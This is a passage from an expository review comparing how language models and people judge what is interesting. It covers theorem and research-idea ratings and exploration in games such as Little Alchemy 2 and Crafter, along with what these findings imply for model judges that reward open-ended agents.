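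A judge that is too consistent would distort a reward like Motif's, in which the gap between two events depends on how reliably the judge prefers one of them. If 60 out of 100 people prefer one event, Motif's formula gives a gap of about 0.4. If a model prefers it 95 times out of 100, the gap is 2.9. The agent would then be strongly rewarded for pursuing an event that only a modest majority of people prefer.

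Models' ratings of interest also tracked difficulty more closely than people's did. Difficulty accounted for an average of 47% of the variation in an individual person's interest ratings. It accounted for at least 90% in the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and more than 80% in most of the others. One person's ten ratings are noisier than a model's repeated ones, which probably explains part of the difference. If the rest is real, a model used as a judge could steer an agent toward tasks mainly because they are hard. OMNI would partly correct for this by measuring whether the agent is making progress.

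Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about what makes a problem interesting. The competitors rated the importance of 11 possible reasons, such as a simple and elegant statement, and their ratings of each reason covered the whole scale. Most models used only one or two points on the scale for each reason, even over 50 answers. Agreement about which problems are interesting therefore doesn't imply agreement about why. The reason matters for drives because a judge that rates a new tool highly for its novelty will lower its ratings of similar tools sooner than one that rates it highly for its usefulness.

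Research ideas are harder to judge, partly because scientists have different interests. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn had GPT-4 write proposals for joint projects between pairs of research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation. One member of each pair rated the idea from 1 to 5. The 110 group leaders who took part rated 4,451 ideas and gave about a quarter of them a 4 or 5.

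Gu and Krenn then gave language models the titles of each rater's recent papers and had them choose which of two ideas would interest that rater more. They ranked the ideas from these choices, much as chess players are ranked from game results. On the same scale as the theorem study, GPT-3.5 scored 0.604 and GPT-4o 0.674. A small network trained on the scientists' own ratings scored 0.632, although it had information only about the scientific concepts involved, not the text of the ideas.

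These scores are low, but even an excellent judge could not get a perfect score, because the ranking mixes ratings from generous and strict scientists, and a judge can't tell from a list of paper titles which kind the rater is. The models were also better at finding a few good ideas than their low scores indicate. About 46% of the ideas in GPT-4o's top five had received a 4 or 5, compared with about 24% of ideas chosen at random.

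### Interest without usefulness

An earlier argument was that if people call something worthwhile because it may help with many later goals, a judge that learned from them should favour generally useful things. Mathlib allows a rough test of the premise about people, because the library records which theorems later proofs use. Gangloff measured how many later results use a theorem, how widely those results are used, and how many areas those results come from.

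Adding these measures to the features of the statement and proof changed the ranking scores by at most 0.003, well within the margin of error. Use was somewhat related to interest, scoring between 0.58 and 0.63 on its own. But it should have predicted mathematicians' choices much better if they singled out theorems mainly for their usefulness in later proofs. They preferred theorems whose proofs were long relative to their statements and rested on deep chains of earlier results from several areas.

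A theorem's interest can therefore differ from its usefulness. A small lemma for rearranging an expression might appear in hundreds of proofs without anyone thinking it worth marking. But Gangloff's measure covers only one kind of usefulness. It doesn't count what a theorem does for physics, engineering or teaching, and the study includes few people who use mathematics in these ways. Gangloff acknowledges that scientists may value a result for what it lets them model, compute or predict.

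Definitions showed the opposite pattern. Mathlib's contributors had marked 2,735 of its 43,306 hand-written definitions as main ones. Later use predicted these choices best, scoring 0.677, while the features available when the definition was written scored 0.609 and the judge scored 0.549, barely above chance. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value definitions for what they make possible, whereas they value theorems for their content.

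A pickaxe in Crafter is more like a definition than a theorem, because its value lies in what the player can do with it. The results for definitions therefore suggest that people's interest in tools follows usefulness, even if their interest in discoveries doesn't. They also suggest that a model may be poor at recognising how useful a new tool is. Pickaxes are easier for it to judge because people have written at length about what they are for, which wouldn't be true of a tool that an agent had just invented.

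Experts do mention usefulness when they explain what they find interesting. Quaresma and Graziani (2026) surveyed geometry experts for *Towards a structural analysis of interesting geometric theorems* and, as Gangloff reports, arrived at six dimensions of interest: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. This needn't contradict the Mathlib result. The experts may have had teaching or applications in mind, or usefulness may matter less in their choices than in their explanations. Language models learn from text that includes both people's explanations and records of what they chose.

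The research ideas are another, weaker sign that the two can differ. Gu and Krenn based some proposals on pairs of concepts that a network predicted would attract many citations, and others on random pairs. Citations roughly measure how much other scientists use a piece of work. The group leaders gave the first kind an average rating of 2.35 and the second 2.45. This small difference could be due to chance, but ideas built on widely cited concepts also received lower ratings despite their higher predicted impact, perhaps because the concepts were already familiar.

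### Whose interest a judge reproduces

Agreement between a judge and "people" depends on which people the researchers chose. Gangloff examined how far the three ways of singling out theorems rest on the same preferences, by fitting one set of shared weights $w_0$ and comparing it with the weights $w_c$ that work best for each group $c$. With $A_c$ as the ranking score for that group, the share of the signal that survives is

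$$s_c=\frac{A_c(w_0)-0.5}{A_c(w_c)-0.5}.$$

For marked theorems, the shared weights score 0.758 and the group's own weights score 0.783. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the shared weights achieve 0.258/0.283, or 91%, of the group's own weights' score. This share is 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones.

Giving each area of mathematics, such as algebra or probability, its own weights did not improve the predictions, but individual mathematicians did differ. Gangloff split each of nearly 500 prolific authors' papers into two halves and estimated the author's preferences from each half. The departures from the average agreed much better between an author's two halves than between random sets of papers from the same field. Personal taste is therefore stable, though its effect was small.

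The shared preferences also carried over, in part, to two other libraries of computer-checked mathematics. In one, Metamath, weights from Mathlib predicted which theorems were on a list of 100 famous results almost as well as Metamath's own weights did, with scores of 0.769 and 0.778. The Mathlib weights did worse than chance, at 0.416, on results with ordinary names, such as the commutative law. People seem to name these elementary laws for a different reason than great theorems, possibly because they need to refer to them so often.

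A share of 99% shows agreement only among mathematicians. Gangloff warns that mathematicians with the same education may have learned to value the same things. Those who write documentation and keep lists may also be more conservative than their colleagues. The other studies also used narrow groups. Gu and Krenn's raters all led groups in one organisation, and 104 of the 110 worked at natural science institutes. Mishra and colleagues recruited people with some interest in mathematics, and point out that beginners and experts might judge differently.

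A model's judgments about a game mostly reflect the views of people who write about it. Motif's judge drew on what players had written about NetHack, and people who write guides tend to be experienced players who want to win. Those who play to see strange monsters, or who stop after an hour, write less. A judge may therefore count careful management of food and health as part of what makes an event promising, even though many players would find it a chore.

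Most chat models also receive further training on people's choices between answers, which could add those raters' tastes. The raters may have preferred responses that sounded sensible or cautious, and this could affect how a model rates a dangerous but fascinating event. Researchers could check this by comparing a model's ratings of the same pairs of events before and after this training. A change in the ratings would show the training's effect, but not whether the new ratings were closer to those of people in general.

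Designers can also use the prompt to choose, to some extent, whose interest the model imitates. Gangloff asked the model how significant or central working mathematicians would consider a result, Gu and Krenn described one particular scientist, and OMNI's prompt described a player who wants to learn many skills. But the model's picture of the people it imitates comes from its training and may be a stereotype.

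### How much judges resemble one another

If different models have the same preferences, replacing the judge will barely change the drives an agent learns from it. Gangloff found that two models from different companies, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, largely agreed in their ratings of theorems. The rank correlation was 0.895, where 1 would mean that they put the theorems in the same order.

Mishra and colleagues found that interest ratings from models in the same family were usually highly correlated. The average correlation was 0.95 among three OpenAI models and 0.90 within both the Qwen and Mistral families, but only 0.65 between two versions of Llama 4.

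Combining models brought the spread of ratings closer to the human one, but only if the models differed enough. The best combination, three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3, was 9.1 points from the human ratings, about as close as two halves of the human group were to each other. The researchers found it by searching every possible combination, which could have inflated the result, but combinations chosen on some problems did equally well on others. Combining GPT-5 with o3 hardly helped, and the pair was still 20.6 points from the human ratings.

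A designer could use several judges in the same way to keep one model's quirks from dominating an agent's reward. But this would not remove a preference that all the judges had learned from similar text. If every model overrated treasure, for example, their average would too.

Models that rate things alike may still act differently. Shi and colleagues' research agents differed in how readily they tried new ideas. These agents had to weigh a new idea against the work they had already put into an old one, whereas Gangloff's judges only had to rate a finished theorem.

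### From rating theorems to acting in a world

Agreement on theorems or ideas shows that a model can recognise much of what people find interesting among things people made. But an open-ended agent's judge often has to rate things people didn't make, and the evidence there is less favourable. Mishra and colleagues had three models write competition problems, removed the faulty ones, and had 30 people rate a selection of the rest. People found them fairly interesting, with average ratings of about 59 to 63 out of 100 depending on which model wrote them. The twelve judges predicted these ratings much less well than they predicted ratings of problems written by people. The best correlation was 0.34, too weak to rule out chance, and the judges that had agreed best with people earlier did no better than the others.

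One possible explanation is that model-written problems differ from human ones in ways the judges handle badly. The group found that the two kinds formed separate clusters when a program arranged them by similarity. People's ratings of the model-written problems may also have varied too little to give the judges much to predict. Either way, a good match on existing human work does not establish that a judge will share people's interest in the tasks that OMNI-EPIC invents, or in a situation that no player has reached.

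Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that an artificial learner may gain more from something other than what interests people. Even perfect agreement between models and people would not answer this objection. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that people and artificial minds might one day share a conception of interestingness, but they see no reason to assume that today's language models already have it.

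The studies also provide very little evidence about survival, resources or control. Reading a theorem is safe and doesn't use it up, and a mathematician who admires one theorem can still use all the others. An agent that goes after a diamond, however, may starve on the way and can't use that time for anything else. Only usefulness has a close counterpart in both settings, so the difference between theorems and definitions is the most relevant result here.

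A more direct comparison would show pairs of events from a game such as Crafter to experienced players, people who have never played and several models, and ask only which event is more interesting. Some pairs would differ in a single respect, such as whether the player is in danger or already owns ten pieces of iron. If the models favoured safety or wealth more than either group of people did, that preference would not accurately reflect what people find interesting. If the models matched the experienced players but not the newcomers, they would have learned what interests people who already know how to win.

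## Novelty and control in how people and models explore

Ratings of theorems and research ideas show what people and models call interesting, but not what they would pursue. Games with no set goal give better evidence of what players pursue, because players have to choose what to do with every move. Some of these games also let researchers measure whether players favor what they have tried least or what will let them do more later.

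### Measuring control

When chance affects what happens, empowerment has to measure more than the number of outcomes an agent can bring about. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, define it for an agent in state $s$ as

$$E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(S';A\mid s),$$

where $A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing each action. $I$ is the mutual information, which is how many bits an observer learns about the action by seeing the outcome. The formula takes the highest value that any way of choosing actions could produce.

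Suppose an agent has four buttons. If each lights a different lamp, an observer can always tell which button the agent pressed, so the agent's empowerment is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. If two buttons light one lamp and two light another, empowerment is 1 bit. If every button lights a lamp at random, empowerment is zero, because an observer can't infer anything about the button from the lamp. A noisy television therefore gives an agent no empowerment, even though it produces prediction error endlessly.

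### Little Alchemy 2

Little Alchemy 2 is an online game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and a player can eventually make a human. The game has 720 elements, and players keep every element they find but get no reward for it. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (about 1.3%) work, so players need some idea of what to try.

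Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed about 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players and compared two explanations of their choices. The first is that players try whatever they have used least. After $T$ attempts, an element $e$ that the player has used $t_e$ times has the uncertainty value

$$U_e=\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e+1}},$$

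and the value of a combination is the sum for its two elements.

The second explanation is that players try to make elements that lead to many others. In this game, an element's empowerment is the number of different elements it can help to make in one further combination. A human leads to 83 and an alien to only one. Players don't know the recipes in advance, so the expected empowerment of combining $A$ and $B$ is

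$$E(A,B)=P(\text{success})\sum_i P(\text{result is } i)\,n_i,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of elements that element $i$ leads to.

The two explanations can favour different moves. Suppose a player has made 100 attempts, using life 3 times, clay 15 times and space never. The player is fairly sure that combining life with space would make an alien, and thinks combining life with clay has an even chance of making a human.

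| Combination | Uncertainty | Chance of success | Leads to | Expected empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and space | 3.22 | 90% | 1 element | 0.9 |
| Life and clay | 1.61 | 50% | 83 elements | 41.5 |

A player who seeks the unfamiliar should try life and space, while one who seeks empowerment should try life and clay, although that combination is less likely to work.

### How people play

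To estimate what players would expect from a combination, Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks on the meanings of the elements' names and part of the game's recipes, then used them to predict the results of combinations not seen in training. The group compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have chosen, and fitted a statistical model that included both empowerment and uncertainty. Empowerment had a weight of 0.38 and uncertainty 0.22, so empowerment helped predict people's choices beyond what uncertainty could, and had the larger effect. The group couldn't fully distinguish choices guided by uncertainty from random ones.

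Two other patterns are consistent with players liking empowerment. The more elements a new element could lead to, the more likely players were to use it on their next move, a pattern that was almost absent in simulated random play. Players were also more likely to continue the game after making empowering elements. They were less likely to continue after recent successes that were not empowering, perhaps because people like to stop just after finding something.

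Part of the effect comes from people wanting their combinations to work, since a failed combination leads to nothing. To remove this part, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures. Using the game's actual recipes, they found a weight of 0.08 for empowerment, or 0.07 with uncertainty included. The effect was small, though still clear in such a large dataset. People seem to favour elements that open up more of the game, but the main result of 0.38 probably overstates how much.

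The group then ran two versions of a similar game, with about 100 paid participants each. One kept the elements' names and pictures, and the other replaced them with invented words and scrambled images. People found 89 elements on average in the first version but only 28 in the second, where empowerment no longer helped to explain their choices. People apparently use what they know about the world to guess what will be useful. Those in the second version may still have wanted empowering elements, but they had no way of recognising them.

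Even in the original game, players' choices don't reveal whether they like control or discovery. Its elements do nothing except make other elements, so a player who wants influence and one who wants a long series of surprises would both choose the human over the alien. Crafter comes closer to testing for control because players can use tools to change their surroundings.

Lidayan and colleagues let adults and children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter for up to 20 minutes with no goal and no visible score. Adults explored further than agents trained for a million steps to seek either varied states or new information. Adults who unlocked more achievements scored higher on the variety of states they visited, the information they gained and their empowerment. In children, overall achievement correlated with variety and empowerment but not with information gained, perhaps because children tried many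 actions that had no effect.

These correlations don't show that a wish for control drove the exploration. The group added up each player's empowerment over all the situations the player had experienced, leaving out movement. A player with a pickaxe can do more in front of a rock than a player without one, so progress in the game also raises this total. None of the agents received a reward for empowerment, so the study didn't test whether seeking it leads to better exploration.

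### How language models play

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared five language models with Brändle and colleagues' players at Little Alchemy 2, giving each model 500 attempts. Each prompt included the rules, the elements found so far and the history of attempts. People found 42 elements on average within 500 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B found 9, Llama 3.1 70B found 25 and GPT-4o found 35. The two models trained to reason at length before answering did better than people. DeepSeek-R1 found 85 elements and OpenAI's o1 found 177. The comparison favours the models, because 90% of the people stopped before 500 attempts.

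Most of the models put almost no weight on empowerment and chose elements mainly by how little they had used them. Only o1 put more weight on empowerment than people did, and it also put the most weight on uncertainty. Making the other models' choices more random led them to try more unfamiliar elements but did not change how much weight they put on empowerment.

Choosing unfamiliar options works well at first and badly later. With $n$ elements there are $n(n+1)/2$ possible pairs, counting an element combined with itself. The four starting elements give 10 pairs, all of which work, but 40 elements give 820, most of which fail. A player then needs to judge which combinations are promising, and knowing which are untried doesn't help much.

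The weights should be interpreted with some caution. Pan and colleagues raised an element's empowerment value after it produced something new and lowered it after a failure, so a high weight partly reflects staying with elements that have worked. The game's recipes are also available online. If o1 learned some of them in training, it could have chosen successful combinations from memory, which would look like a preference for empowerment.

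The group also examined the internal features of Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text through 80 layers in turn. The features most closely related to uncertainty and to the model's choice were in the first two layers, while the one most closely related to empowerment was in layer 72. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model chooses before it has processed how empowering an element is, which is why their title says "too fast". Switching off the empowerment feature reduced the model's already small use of empowerment, but strengthening the feature didn't improve play. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step and consider future possibilities didn't significantly help either.

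The model had information about empowerment but hardly used it when choosing. So a model that plays without regard to control might still recognise it when used as a judge to compare two events.

### Newer models and another alchemy game

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test with newer reasoning models. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) uses Little Alchemy 2 to study how groups share discoveries, but its players are simulations that approximate human decisions.

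*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent comparison, though it uses a different game. It compared several models with 175 people. On each turn, the player chose which of six potions to make, picked two or four ingredients in order and found out whether the recipe was right. Knowing some recipes helped players work out others. After 144 turns, an unannounced test covered all six potions. The table gives averages. Centaur is a model trained on data from psychology experiments. GPT-5.4 played through a website like the one people used, while the other models played in text.

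| Player | Success when choosing freely | Success in the test | Chose the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 18% | 84% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept using it, so it succeeded often but learned little. People tried more potions, failed more often and knew more at the end, although nobody had told them about the test or paid them to learn. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned even more than people did, but its runs varied less than theirs. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5's success rate rose to 99%, but it still repeated its last potion 98% of the time. Instructions to behave like a student taking part in a study made little difference.

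Molinaro and colleagues present these results as a warning to anyone who uses models as stand-ins for human interest, citing OMNI and OMNI-EPIC as examples. The warning applies more to models' default behavior than to their judgments when asked what is interesting. The game's prompt described making potions and didn't ask for anything new or interesting, so GPT-5 may have treated each full flask as a success. A judge that followed the examples in OMNI's prompt would reject such repetition as boring. The study didn't measure empowerment, so it can't show whether control influences newer models' choices more.

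### Gathering information

Models' neglect of empowerment in Little Alchemy 2 could reflect a lack of skill as much as a lack of interest. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models gather information when they have a goal. In the simplest task, a model had to find which feature of an object, such as being blue, brought a reward. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 were almost as efficient as the best possible strategy. When the reward depended on two features together, most models did much worse, but Gemini 2.5 Pro remained close to the best strategy. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a search for causes. People and the stronger models quickly ruled out most explanations when any one of several causes was enough to produce the effect, but needed many more tests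 when causes had to act together.

Sawyer and colleagues' harder test was Alchemy, a Google DeepMind environment unrelated to Little Alchemy 2. A model uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones. The hidden rules stay the same for ten rounds, so what a model learns early should help it later. Without help, no model improved significantly over the rounds, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did well from the start. When prompted after each round to summarise their observations, all the models except o4-mini improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also recovered after the rules changed without warning when they had summaries and some hints about the game, but their performance collapsed without this help.

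The models were therefore better at picking an informative action than at building on what they had learned over many rounds. An agent that seeks empowerment also needs to build on what it has learned, because an empowering element is useful only through later combinations. Asking for summaries was enough to improve most models, so Sawyer and colleagues see no fundamental barrier and expect general improvements in models to remove some of these weaknesses.

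### From choosing to judging

If human interest includes a liking for control and a model's choices reflect less of it, an agent that relies on the model to judge what is interesting may seek control less than people do. This risk is greatest in systems like Voyager, where the model chooses the tasks and no further training could correct a neglect of control. The prompt can still compensate, as Voyager's does with an instruction to get better tools.

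The inference is weaker for a model that judges another agent's behaviour. Pan and colleagues' models had to choose their next move from a growing list of options, while the judge in Motif or SENSEI compares two events that have already happened. The two Llama 3.1 models played Little Alchemy 2 poorly, yet both produced useful rewards as ONI's judges in NetHack. SENSEI's desk experiment also suggested that a judge can favour control without instructions to do so. If o1's high weight on empowerment reflects a real preference, a judge based on a reasoning model might lead an agent to seek empowerment more strongly than people do.

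Training can also induce a drive towards control. Suppose a judge rates every new element in Little Alchemy 2 equally, so that each earns a reward of 1. Making an alien then leads to one more reward, while making a human leads to up to 83 more. With enough training, and a discount factor that gives later rewards some weight, the agent would learn to make the human first. Lidayan and colleagues' results in Crafter are consistent with this. Their agents trained to seek new information reached higher empowerment than the children, although these agents took a million steps and the children about 1,300.
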